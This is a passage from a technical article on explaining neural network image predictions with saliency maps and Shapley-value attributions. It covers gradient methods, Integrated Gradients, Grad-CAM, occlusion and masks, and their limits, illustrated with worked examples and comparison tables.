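# Saliency maps and Shapley-value attributions as explanations of neural network predictions, and their limits

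## What feature attribution is and what it is asked to explain

Feature attribution is a family of methods for interpreting the predictions of machine-learning models. Given one input and one output, such a method assigns each feature of the input (a pixel, a region of an image, a column of a table) a number that represents its influence on that output. For an image, researchers usually draw the numbers as a heatmap over the picture, called a saliency map. The two dominant groups are gradient methods, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, and Shapley-value methods, which divide a prediction among features using a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Both address the problem that the most accurate models are often so complex that even experts struggle to explain a given prediction.

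### From pixels to a label

The book chapter *Saliency Maps* uses a photograph of a dog next to a book as an example. The classifier is VGG-16, a neural network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to distinguish 1,000 categories. It labelled the photograph "greyhound" with a probability of 35 per cent.

The network's input is a list of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Each unit in the first layer takes a small patch of pixels, multiplies every value by a weight set during training, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The next layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and so on through the network, with some steps that shrink the image. The last layer has one unit per category, and its output is that category's class score, or logit.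 Class scores can be negative or very large, and they don't add up to a fixed total.

A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of all the results:

P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σ exp(S(k)), where the sum runs over all categories k.

A toy classifier with only three categories might give greyhound a score of 3, whippet 2 and bookcase 0. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 71, 26 and 4 per cent, which add up to 101 because of rounding. The category with the highest score becomes the label, and with 1,000 categories, a probability of 35 per cent can easily be the highest.

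An attribution always explains one output, and the choice of output matters. If the whippet score in the toy example drops from 2 to 0, the probability of greyhound rises to 91 per cent, although the greyhound score hasn't changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, encountered this problem when they generated images that a network would score highly for a given class. Maximising the class's probability can work by lowering the scores of other classes, so they maximised the class score instead. They also used the class score for their saliency maps.

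### What a weight means, and why a deep network has none to offer

Take a much simpler classifier, in which the score of a category is

S = w·x + b.

Here x is the list of pixel values, w is a list of weights, one per pixel, and b is a constant; w·x is the sum of the pixel values, each multiplied by its weight. If pixel 7 has a weight of 2, raising its value by one unit raises the score by 2, whatever the image and the values of the other pixels. Simonyan and colleagues start from this model and take the size of each weight in it as the importance of its pixel.

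Even for a linear model, attribution can be defined in more than one way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, observe that people who debug linear models usually look at each feature's weight times its value. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derive the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average, assuming that the features are independent. For example, in a two-pixel image, pixel A might have weight 3 and value 0 (black), and pixel B weight 1 and value 0.8, with both pixels averaging 0.5 over the training images. By weight alone, A matters three times as much as B. By weight times value, A gets 0 and B gets 0.8. Measured against the average image, A gets −1.5 and B gets +0.3, so A's darkness lowered the score more than B's brightness raised it.

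All three figures are correct. The weight is how much the score changes per unit change in the pixel. Weight times value is how much the score would drop if the pixel were black, and the last figure is how much the pixel contributes to the difference between this image's score and an average image's. Only in a linear model can all of this be read directly from the weights, and even then we have to choose which question to answer.

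In a deep network, the effect of a pixel depends on the other pixels. Brightening a pixel may raise the greyhound score where it sharpens the edge of an ear and do nothing on a blank wall. No single list of weights therefore describes the model for all inputs, although, as *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) notes, the relationships become easier to describe around one particular prediction. Simonyan and colleagues therefore replace the network with the linear model that fits it best near one image. The weights of this linear model are the gradient, which differs from image to image. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the class score changes as that value alone changes by a tiny amount. Where the gradient is large, a small change to the pixel moves the score a lot.

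A gradient only describes the immediate surroundings of the input, so it can be badly misleading. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, give an example where their own method fails. Three clusters of points lie side by side, and the middle cluster belongs to a different category from the outer two, so only the horizontal position matters for the classification. The probability of the middle cluster's category peaks at the cluster's centre. The slope there is zero, so the gradient assigns no influence to the only coordinate that matters. They suggest using the curvature in such cases, which identifies the right coordinate but not a direction, and also fails where the probability is completely flat.

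The other approach is to compare the input with a more distant one. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that whenever people assign blame, they compare what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. They define an attribution as a list of contributions, one per feature, relative to a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. For object recognition they propose a black image, for which the network's prediction is close to neutral. Other users prefer a grey image or a collection of images. The quantity to divide among the features is then the output for the actual image minus the output for the baseline, and a method has the property of completeness if its attributions add up to exactly this difference.

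The choice of baseline affects the attributions. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, multiplies by the difference between each pixel and its baseline value. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that black pixels therefore get almost no attribution when the baseline is black. The dog's black nose could be decisive for the greyhound score and still be missing from the map. Pixel A in the two-pixel image is a simpler example of the same problem. The paper also expresses doubt that any single baseline suits every input.

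### Where the methods come from

Given an image, a category and a trained network, Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank the pixels "based on their influence on the score". They expected the top pixels to coincide with the object, and they used the maps to locate objects. In a 2013 competition their procedure had an error rate of 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner. That is respectable, since their network had learned only from category labels and the winner had been able to learn from marked object positions. The result is evidence that the maps carry information about where the object is, but they did not claim to have established why the network gives the object its category.

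In research on human vision, "saliency map" also means a map of the places in a picture that draw people's eyes first. Researchers check these maps against eye-tracking recordings. A classifier's saliency map doesn't predict where people look, so it can be correct even when it highlights a corner of the image that no person would look at.

The gradient line goes back at least to Baehrens and colleagues, who explained single decisions by the gradient of the class probability at a time when most methods ranked features for a data set as a whole. Simonyan and colleagues acknowledge them as forerunners. The other line began in economics in 1953, when the mathematician Lloyd Shapley sought to put a value on the prospect of having to play a game. His solution, reissued online as *A value for n-person games* (2009), follows uniquely from three axioms. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical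 Economics*, Shapley (1967) described a player's value as what that player can be expected to add to a coalition that forms at random. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, treated the features of an input as the players and defined the payoff as the difference between the model's prediction for that input and its average prediction. Lundberg and Lee then showed that six existing methods all produce explanations of the same additive form, and proposed Shapley values as the standard for the whole class under the name SHAP. Sundararajan and colleagues point out a link between the two lines, since integrated gradients also correspond to a rule from the economics of cost-sharing.

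### What people hope to get from a ranking

All of these researchers had practical hopes for attributions, and the hopes differ a good deal.

Developers want to find faults in their networks, particularly shortcuts, which are features that go with a category in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. If most of the horse photographs in a training set carried the same watermark, a network could do well on similar photographs by detecting the watermark, and then fail on horse photographs without it. A heatmap that highlights the watermark would seem to reveal this fault. But Sundararajan and colleagues, who list debugging among the uses of their method, note that when an attribution looks strange, it is hard to tell whether the model or the attribution method is at fault.

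Companies may need to justify a decision to the person it affects. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that a product could display attributions as the rationale for a recommendation. They also say completeness is clearly desirable for a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit data, because the size of the premium matters. A customer who gets a high quote may want to know which entries in her file raised it above the usual level, and what she could change to lower it. These two questions can have different answers even in a linear model, as the two-pixel image shows.

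Attributions are also meant to help people trust predictions. In an example from Štrumbelj and Kononenko, a model gives a passenger on the *Titanic* a 67 per cent chance of survival, compared with a rate of 32 per cent for all passengers. Being female accounts for the increase, while travelling third class counts against her and being an adult does so slightly. They argue that such a breakdown makes a prediction easier to understand and trust, particularly for doctors, who they say are reluctant to use machine-learning models that often perform better than they do. Lundberg and Lee ask for "appropriate user trust", which is stricter because it has to fall when the model is wrong. Another picture in *Saliency Maps*, though only a single example, suggests how hard that could be. VGG-16 labelled an octopus as an eel with a probability of 70 per cent, twice as high as for the greyhound. One of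 the saliency maps for that error mostly highlighted the animal, as one would hope to see if the label had been right, so a user relying on that map would have had no warning of the mistake.

The most ambitious hope for feature attribution is to learn about the world from a model trained on data. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations, using counts of 142 molecular substructures as features. They computed gradients for 4,512 compounds that the classifier had not trained on and ranked the substructures by their average gradient. Nine of the ten substructures in their data that chemists already knew to be harmful ranked near the top, and the five known to be protective ranked near the bottom, with an average rank of 138. The gradients also matched a 1983 finding that epoxides, a group that generally makes molecules mutagenic, do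 not have this effect in steroids.

I think this is the best case for attribution in the early literature, but it had two advantages that image classification lacks. Every feature was a named substructure with a chemical meaning, and there was an independent list to check the ranking against. Drawing conclusions about chemistry from the attributions also requires the model to be right. Baehrens and colleagues state that their method explains the classifier's decision even when the classifier makes many errors.

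There is no such list for the dog and the book. *Saliency Maps* compares three gradient-based methods on that photograph. Two of them highlight the dog and some areas around the book, and the third highlights only the book. A developer could take the third map as evidence of a shortcut or as a sign that the method doesn't work, and can't tell which from the maps alone. The usefulness of a ranking of features may therefore depend on whether the aim is to expose a shortcut, justify a decision, help a user judge when to trust a prediction, or learn something about the world.

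## How saliency maps are computed

The three maps of the dog and the book disagree because each comes from a different calculation on the same network. Most saliency maps come from one of nine calculations. Seven work back from the class score towards the pixels, while the other two, occlusion and learned masks, alter the picture and measure how the output changes. The results look alike once coloured, even though their values measure different things.

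### The plain gradient

The linear model that stands in for the network near an image x₀ is the first-order Taylor expansion of the class score S:

S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + w·(x − x₀)

Here w is the gradient of S at x₀, with one number for each of the picture's 150,528 values. Simonyan and colleagues compute the whole gradient in a single pass of backpropagation, the procedure also used to train networks. The pass starts with the number 1 at the class score and works back through the layers. At each connection it multiplies the number that has arrived by the connection's weight, and where several connections meet it adds up the results. Some layers also include a step called ReLU, which outputs a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. On the way back, the number passes through this step unchanged if the input was positive but becomes zero if the input was negative, because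 a tiny change to a negative input wouldn't have changed anything further on.

A heatmap needs one number per pixel, but the gradient has three, for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues drop the signs and keep the largest:

M(i, j) = max over the three colours of |w(i, j, colour)|

If the gradient at a pixel is 0.2 for red, −0.5 for green and 0.1 for blue, the map shows 0.5, the largest of the three absolute values. A small change in one of the pixel's colours would move the score by half as much. The map doesn't show which colour this is, or whether increasing it would raise or lower the score.

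One reason to drop the sign is that it can depend on whether an object is lighter or darker than its background. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example of a classifier that recognises balls. Brightening a white ball on a dark background raises the score, while brightening a dark ball on a bright background lowers it. They got clearer maps for photographs without the signs. In the usual data set of handwritten digits, however, the digits are always white, so a positive sign does indicate evidence for the category. They also cap the highest values at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

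Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, raise a more basic objection to gradient maps. In a linear classifier the gradient is the same for every image, so the map for "greyhound" would be identical for a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a bookcase. They argue that this problem is smaller in deep networks but still present, which could explain why gradient maps are diffuse and often strong where there is nothing obvious to see.

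A common remedy is to multiply each pixel's gradient by its value. In a linear model without a constant, these products add up to the score. The maps also look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the image itself, because a black-and-white edge in the image produces an edge in the product even if the gradient has none.

### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

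The gradient can be zero for a feature that determined the output. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output equals x from x = 0 to x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, and so is the gradient multiplied by the input, even though raising x, the only input, from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. This is called saturation. Something similar could happen in an image classifier if the dog's ear were already so clear that making it slightly clearer didn't change the output.

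Integrated Gradients avoids the problem by measuring the slope all the way from a baseline x′ to the input x. The attribution of feature i is

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫₀¹ g(i, α) dα

where g(i, α) is the gradient for feature i at the point x′ + α(x − x′). With a black baseline, these points are copies of the picture that brighten from black to the original. The integral is the average gradient over all the copies, and the factor in front of it is the distance that the feature has travelled.

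In the one-input network with a baseline of 0, the point at α is 2α. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path, where 2α is below 1, and 0 for the second half, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output.

This always works out, for any number of features. When α grows by a tiny amount dα, feature i moves by (x(i) − x′(i)) dα and changes the output by that distance times its gradient. Adding up these changes over all features gives the change in the output for that step, and adding up the steps gives the whole difference between input and baseline. Integrated Gradients adds up the same small changes in another order, over all the steps for one feature at a time. The total has to be the same:

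Σ IG(i) = F(x) − F(x′)

This property is called completeness, and according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. An attribution of 0.1 stands for 0.1 of the output, so it makes sense to add attributions together. Sundararajan and colleagues added them for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46 per cent of the prediction, and all other pairs −3 per cent. Sums of plain gradients could not be interpreted as shares of the prediction in this way.

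In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. With 25 evenly spaced points, the one-input example gives 0.96 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually keep the error within 5 per cent, and they advise users to check that the attributions roughly add up to the difference in output.

Completeness determines the sum of the attributions but not how to divide it among the features. Suppose the output is the smaller of two features, min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). On the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is the smaller feature, so Integrated Gradients gives it the full 1 and gives x₂ nothing. If we instead raise x₁ to 1 and then raise x₂, the output stays at 0 until x₂ rises, so x₂ gets the full 1. Shapley values average over both orders and give each feature 1/2. All three attributions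 satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring theirs to the even split is "somewhat subjective".

They justify the straight line by arguing that no other single path always gives equal credit to features that play the same role and have the same values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, concludes that this proof and several later ones strengthen the case for Integrated Gradients. It adds that each proof starts by assuming a particular class of methods and a path.

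### How the baseline changes the map

Because of the factor x(i) − x′(i), a black baseline gives no score to black pixels such as those of the dog's nose.

A two-pixel picture of a black ball on white paper shows how much this matters. Let a be the brightness of the ball pixel and b that of the paper pixel, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and let the score be ReLU(b − a), the contrast between them. The picture has a = 0 and b = 1, so its score is 1. On the way from any uniform baseline to this picture, the gradient is −1 for the ball and +1 for the paper. Integrated Gradients gives the following attributions:

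| Baseline | Score of the baseline | Ball pixel | Paper pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grey | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 1, so we can't use completeness to choose between them. Someone who saw only the map with the black baseline might conclude that the ball played no part in the classification.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, and all three qualify. They also want the baseline to contain no signal, because an image can score zero and still have content. For example, tiny, carefully chosen changes to a photograph of a microscope could bring its score for "elephant" to zero, but attributions computed with that photograph as the baseline would partly reflect the microscope. A black image meets this requirement, as does an image of random noise, and grey and white seem no worse in the two-pixel example.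 One reason they give for choosing black is that it may show edges more cleanly.

The baseline also affects how people interpret a map. Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method, with a black baseline, to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of the lesions received positive attributions and the interiors negative ones, so they concluded that the network focuses on the lesion's boundary. But a negative attribution here means that brightening the interior from black lowered the score on average, so a network that detects dark spots could produce the same pattern.

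*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews alternative baselines, including a blurred copy of the picture, random pixels and the image that differs most from the input. BlurIG, one variant, follows a path from a completely blurred picture to the sharp one. Another, expected gradients, averages the attributions over many baselines drawn from a chosen distribution. In the two-pixel picture, averaging over black and white baselines gives each pixel 0.5, which seems sensible, but someone still has to choose the distribution. Wang and colleagues find advantages and disadvantages in every option. Readers can therefore learn little from an Integrated Gradients map unless they know its baseline.

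### Averaging away the noise

Plain gradient maps are speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suggest that the network may depend on pixels scattered across the picture, or that the gradient may fluctuate with changes to the picture that are too small to matter. To test the second explanation, they gradually changed a picture into a copy that a person couldn't tell apart from the original, and recorded the gradient of one pixel along the way. The gradient changed considerably, although the network labelled every image correctly.

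Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of n noisy copies of the picture:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

The user chooses the standard deviation σ of the random noise. Like a gradient, the result measures sensitivity, but it is averaged over the neighbourhood of the picture. This doesn't solve the problem of saturation. In the one-input network at x = 2, the result is still 0 unless the noise takes some copies below 1. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and they saw little change beyond 50 copies.

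"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that, in a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad maps were consistently more coherent than plain gradient and Integrated Gradients maps. The maps were judged by appearance because there was no correct map to compare them with. If the network depends on scattered pixels, a smoother map could be less accurate. The paper acknowledges that the sharpening may have causes other than the one it proposes.

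*AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some of the noisy copies are not valid pictures. If white is 1, a pixel has a value of 0.95 and σ is 0.1, then about 31 per cent of the copies are brighter than white at that pixel. The average then includes gradients for inputs that the network could never receive. *AdaptGrad* attributes much of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these copies.

### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

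Both methods are backpropagation with a different rule for ReLU. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) developed deconvolution in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to find which part of a picture had activated a particular unit. They set all other activations in the unit's layer to zero and then ran the network's operations in reverse. Some layers keep only the largest value in each small region, so they recorded where that value had been and put it back in the same place. They then applied ReLU to the result, filtered it with flipped versions of the network's filters, and repeated these steps until they reached the pixels.

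Simonyan and colleagues showed that this procedure matches backpropagation everywhere except at ReLU. Backpropagation sets a number to zero if the ReLU's input was negative on the way up. Deconvolution ignores that input and sets a number to zero if the number itself is negative on the way back. Guided backpropagation, introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), applies both rules. In the notation of *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), with x for the ReLU's input, R for the number that arrives on the way back, and 1[x > 0] equal to 1 if x is positive and 0 otherwise, the rules are:

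- gradient: 1[x > 0] · R
- deconvolution: max(0, R)
- guided backpropagation: max(0, 1[x > 0] · R)

Four cases cover everything that can happen:

| ReLU's input | Number arriving on the way back | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation keeps a number only when the unit was active and increasing its activation would have raised the output. This gives crisp maps, but the numbers are no longer rates of change. *Striving for Simplicity* itself describes them as an "imputed version" of the gradient. Wang and colleagues point out that neither method can identify features that count against a category.

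A more serious weakness of guided backpropagation is that its maps hardly depend on the label they are meant to explain. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) computed maps for "cat" and "dog" on a photograph of both animals, and the two maps were nearly identical. A map's crispness is also poor evidence that it reflects how the network made its prediction, because some gradient-based maps barely change when researchers scramble the weights in the network's top layer, as Bau (2024) recounts in *Salience Maps*.

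### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the output and divide it up. Each unit receives a share, called its relevance, and the shares in every layer must add up to the output f(x). A unit k with relevance R(k) passes it down to the units that feed into it in proportion to what each contributed. Unit i receives

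R(k) × a(i)w(i, k) / Σ a(h)w(h, k)

where a is a unit's activation, w is the weight of its connection to k, and the sum runs over all units h that feed into k.

Suppose a unit with a relevance of 2 has two inputs. One has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 1.5. The other has an activation of 1 and a weight of −0.5, so it contributes −0.5, for a total of 1. Dividing the relevance in proportion to the contributions gives the first input 2 × 1.5/1 = 3 and the second 2 × (−0.5)/1 = −1, which add up to the original 2. Each input unit then adds up the relevance it receives from all the units above it and passes the total down in the same way. At the pixels, positive relevance is evidence for the category and negative relevance is evidence against it.

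The rule produces very large values when the contributions nearly cancel. If they were 1.5 and −1.49, the two inputs would receive 300 and −298. Users therefore often add a small constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applied the method to images of tissue, set ε to 1 in the fully connected classification layer and used a different rule in the convolutional layers. Adding ε makes the numbers more stable, but they no longer add up to the output. In the worked example, an ε of 1 doubles the denominator, so the inputs receive 1.5 and −0.5 and half of the relevance is lost.

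Bach and colleagues state that many different solutions satisfy their requirement and that some of them are useless. One solution they describe gives every pixel a score with the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel can count as evidence against the category.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that the method can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. In their example, one network subtracts 1 from a feature before the first ReLU and the other subtracts it afterwards. A further ReLU makes the outputs equal for every input, but the relevances differ. This is a clear defect if we want to explain how the output depends on the picture, but less clearly a defect if we want to follow the calculation inside a particular network, because the two networks calculate the output differently.

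Wang and colleagues report that, ignoring the stabilising constant, the basic rule matches gradient times input up to a scaling factor. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also reduces to gradient times input in networks where doubling every pixel value doubles the score. In those networks, the gradient is the same at every brightness, so averaging it makes no difference. These methods can therefore agree because of their mathematics, and their agreement shouldn't always count as independent confirmation.

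### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops at a layer inside the network, usually the last convolutional one. In VGG-16 this layer consists of several hundred channels, each of which is a grid of 14 by 14 activations that records where in the picture one learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju and colleagues first compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every activation in channel k, written A(k), and average it over the grid's 196 positions. This average is the channel's weight:

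α(k) = average over all positions of ∂S/∂A(k)

They then add up the channels, each multiplied by its weight, and set negative results to zero:

L = ReLU(Σ α(k) A(k))

Finally they enlarge the grid to the size of the picture, filling in the values between grid points by interpolation.

Suppose one channel responds to floppy ears and has a weight of 0.5 for "greyhound", while another responds to book spines and has a weight of −1. Where the ear channel has an activation of 4 and the book channel 0, the map shows 2. If the book channel's activation is 3 instead, the weighted sum is 2 − 3 = −1, which the map shows as 0. Real channels aren't labeled with the patterns they respond to, and the map adds them all together, so a bright spot doesn't show which pattern produced it.

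Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to zero so that the map shows only evidence for the category. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects. Unlike guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM separated the cat from the dog. Its localisation error for the network's top label was 56.5 per cent, compared with 61.1 per cent for the plain gradient on the same network.

The values in a Grad-CAM map are not shares of the score. Bau notes that averaging the gradient over the grid has no simple theoretical justification and that people do it because it works well in practice. The map is also coarse, since each grid cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 picture, and the activation in a cell depends on a much larger part of the picture. Enlarging the grid to the size of the picture gives the heatmap its smooth outlines.

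To recover detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map. For a picture that the network labelled "tiger cat", the Grad-CAM map covered the cat but didn't show why the network had chosen that kind of cat. The combined map also highlighted the stripes. Its fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, so it also has that method's weaknesses.

### Occlusion and learned masks

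Zeiler and Fergus also tried something much simpler. They wanted to know whether a classifier identifies the object or relies on its surroundings, so they slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct category at each position. The score of a position is the drop in that probability:

M(position) = P(c for the picture) − P(c with the square at that position)

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when a square covered the dog's face, and the label changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel in one of the network's upper layers responded to the lettering on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel. The strongest activation in a network therefore doesn't always matter most for the label.

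An occlusion score is a direct measurement that requires only the network's outputs. Bau notes that the shape of the square and the choice to cover rather than blur are arbitrary, and that a single map takes hundreds of runs. Occlusion can also miss features that substitute for each other. If a classifier's greyhound score is the larger of two ear signals, both equal to 1, covering either ear leaves the score at 1. Both ears then get an occlusion score of zero, although they are the only features that affect the output.

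Fong and Vedaldi look for the best region to delete instead of trying out one fixed shape. Their mask m gives each pixel u a value between 1 (keep) and 0 (delete). Deleting can mean blurring, adding noise or replacing the pixel with an average colour μ. In the last case the altered picture is

x̃(u) = m(u)x(u) + (1 − m(u))μ

They then search for the mask that minimises

λ Σ (1 − m(u)) + P(c for x̃)

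The first term penalises each deleted pixel by an amount set by λ, and the second is the category's probability after the deletion. The search starts with a small circular mask in the centre of the picture and improves it over 300 rounds, using the gradient of this sum with respect to the mask. In one example, blurring the region the search found reduced the probability of "flute" from 99.7 to 0.07 per cent.

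A saliency map can be computed as a deletion mask, which marks the smallest region whose removal makes the network lose its prediction, or as a preservation mask, which marks the smallest region that has to stay for the network to keep it. If either of an animal's two ears is enough for the prediction, a deletion mask has to remove both, but a preservation mask needs to keep only one. Both masks are correct, although they highlight different parts of the picture.

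A gradient map describes how the score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel on its own, while a mask is the smallest region whose removal, all at once, makes the category disappear. Saturation is much less of a problem for the mask because deletion is a large change. In the one-input network, replacing x = 2 with 0 lowers the output by 1. But someone has to decide what counts as deletion, which is the baseline problem again. Fong and Vedaldi say that the meaning of an explanation depends largely on the kind of change considered.

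The search can also find changes that lower the predicted probability of an object without removing it. One mask added swirls along the rim of a cup and reduced the probability of "espresso" from 99.6 per cent to zero. Another left a maypole intact and added unnatural patterns to the sky. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi use a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values, penalise abrupt changes within it, and randomly shift the picture by a few pixels during the search. The final mask depends on these settings as well as on the network.

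Masks have the advantage that anyone can test them by editing the picture. In a photograph of a pickup truck, another method had highlighted the rear bumper. Blurring a box around the bumper raised the probability of the correct label from 72 to 85 per cent, while blurring the mask's region instead lowered it to 2 per cent. In a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask highlighted a spoon and not the jar of sauce. Blurring the jar reduced the probability from 61 to 35 per cent, while blurring the spoon instead reduced it to 1.5 per cent. The mask had exposed a likely shortcut, but to explain it Fong and Vedaldi had to look at some of the training images for this category, in which spoons did appear to be more common than jars.

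### Vision transformers and current use

Deconvolution, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM are methods for convolutional networks, while Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation applied to a wider range of models from the start. Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers. These cut the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and combine information from all the tokens in attention layers.

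The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients work on vision transformers without modification, since they need only the gradient at the pixels, and occlusion and learned masks carry over too. Grad-CAM needs adjustment. The patch tokens can replace its grid of activations, but many vision transformers predict the label from one extra token. In those models, the patch tokens in the final layer's output have no effect on the score, so users have to apply Grad-CAM at an earlier point. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation don't transfer directly because they rely on ReLU, and standard vision transformers use a smoother function instead. Attention multiplies activations by each other, so layer-wise relevance propagation needs additional rules to handle it, and researchers have proposed some.

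The network already computes attention weights, but using them as a saliency map can be misleading because information can reach the output by routes that the weights don't capture. Sundararajan and colleagues gave this warning about language models that combined attention with other mechanisms. It also applies to vision transformers, which likewise carry each token's information past the attention layers.

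There are no good figures on how often people use each method, but the older ones are clearly still in use. In 2024 Bau described Integrated Gradients as probably the most widespread gradient-based method and Grad-CAM as widely used in practice. Researchers in veterinary radiography compared Grad-CAM with methods derived from it in 2025, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats Integrated Gradients as a standard method. Much of the newer work refines these methods by changing the path, the baseline or the way of averaging. Wang and colleagues review many such refinements of Integrated Gradients and conclude that the maps still contain visible noise.

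For a convolutional network that takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Access needed | Baseline needed | Resolution | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gradient at the pixels | No | Pixel | No |
| SmoothGrad | Gradient at the pixels | No, but a noise level | Pixel | No |
| Deconvolution | All layers, with a changed ReLU rule | No | Pixel | No |
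| Guided backpropagation | All layers, with a changed ReLU rule | No | Pixel | No |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradient at the pixels | Yes | Pixel | Yes, apart from numerical error |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | All weights and activations | No | Pixel | Yes with the basic rule, not with ε |
| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients of one layer | No | 14 × 14 grid, enlarged | No |
| Occlusion | Outputs only | Yes, the colour of the square | Size of the square | No |
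| Learned masks | Outputs and gradients | Yes, a blur, colour or noise | 28 × 28 grid, enlarged | No |

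## How Shapley values divide a prediction among features

If either of a dog's ears is enough for a network to predict "greyhound", occlusion gives each ear a score of zero, because hiding one leaves the other visible. Shapley values avoid this by adding the features in every possible order and averaging how much each one changes the score. Suppose the greyhound score is 0 with neither ear visible and 1 with one or both. The first ear to be added raises the score by 1, and the second adds nothing. Each ear comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2.

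### Three regions in six orders

A cooperative game assigns a value to each coalition, meaning any subset of the players. Here the players are the features, and the value function v gives the model's output when only the features in the coalition are present. Users normally subtract the output with no features present, so that the empty coalition has a value of 0.

Take a photograph of a dog on a lawn that consists of three regions, and suppose that the greyhound score behaves as follows:

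| Regions present | v |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Ear | 1 |
| Snout | 2 |
| Grass | 0 |
| Ear and snout | 5 |
| Ear and grass | 1 |
| Snout and grass | 3 |
| All three | 6 |

To find the Shapley values, we reveal the regions one at a time, record how much each one adds to the score, and repeat this for all six possible orders:

| Order | Ear adds | Snout adds | Grass adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, snout, grass | 1 | 4 | 1 |
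| Ear, grass, snout | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Snout, ear, grass | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Snout, grass, ear | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Grass, ear, snout | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Grass, snout, ear | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The averages are the Shapley values. Every row adds up to 6, so the averages do too. With n features, the general formula for feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

where the sum runs over every subset T that doesn't contain i, and |T| is the number of features in T. The second bracket is what i adds to T. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in T come before i. For the ear, the four subsets are the empty set, the snout, the grass, and the snout with the grass, which gives 1/3 × 1 + 1/6 × 3 + 1/6 × 1 + 1/3 × 3 = 2.

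The averages leave out how the regions interact. The ear and the snout score 5 together but only 1 and 2 separately, and the grass adds to the score only when the snout is visible. A different network, in which the ear always adds 2, the snout 3.5 and the grass 0.5, would have the same Shapley values.

### What the axioms settle

Shapley values are the only division that satisfies four axioms in every game:

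- Efficiency, which is completeness under another name: the values add up to v for all features together.
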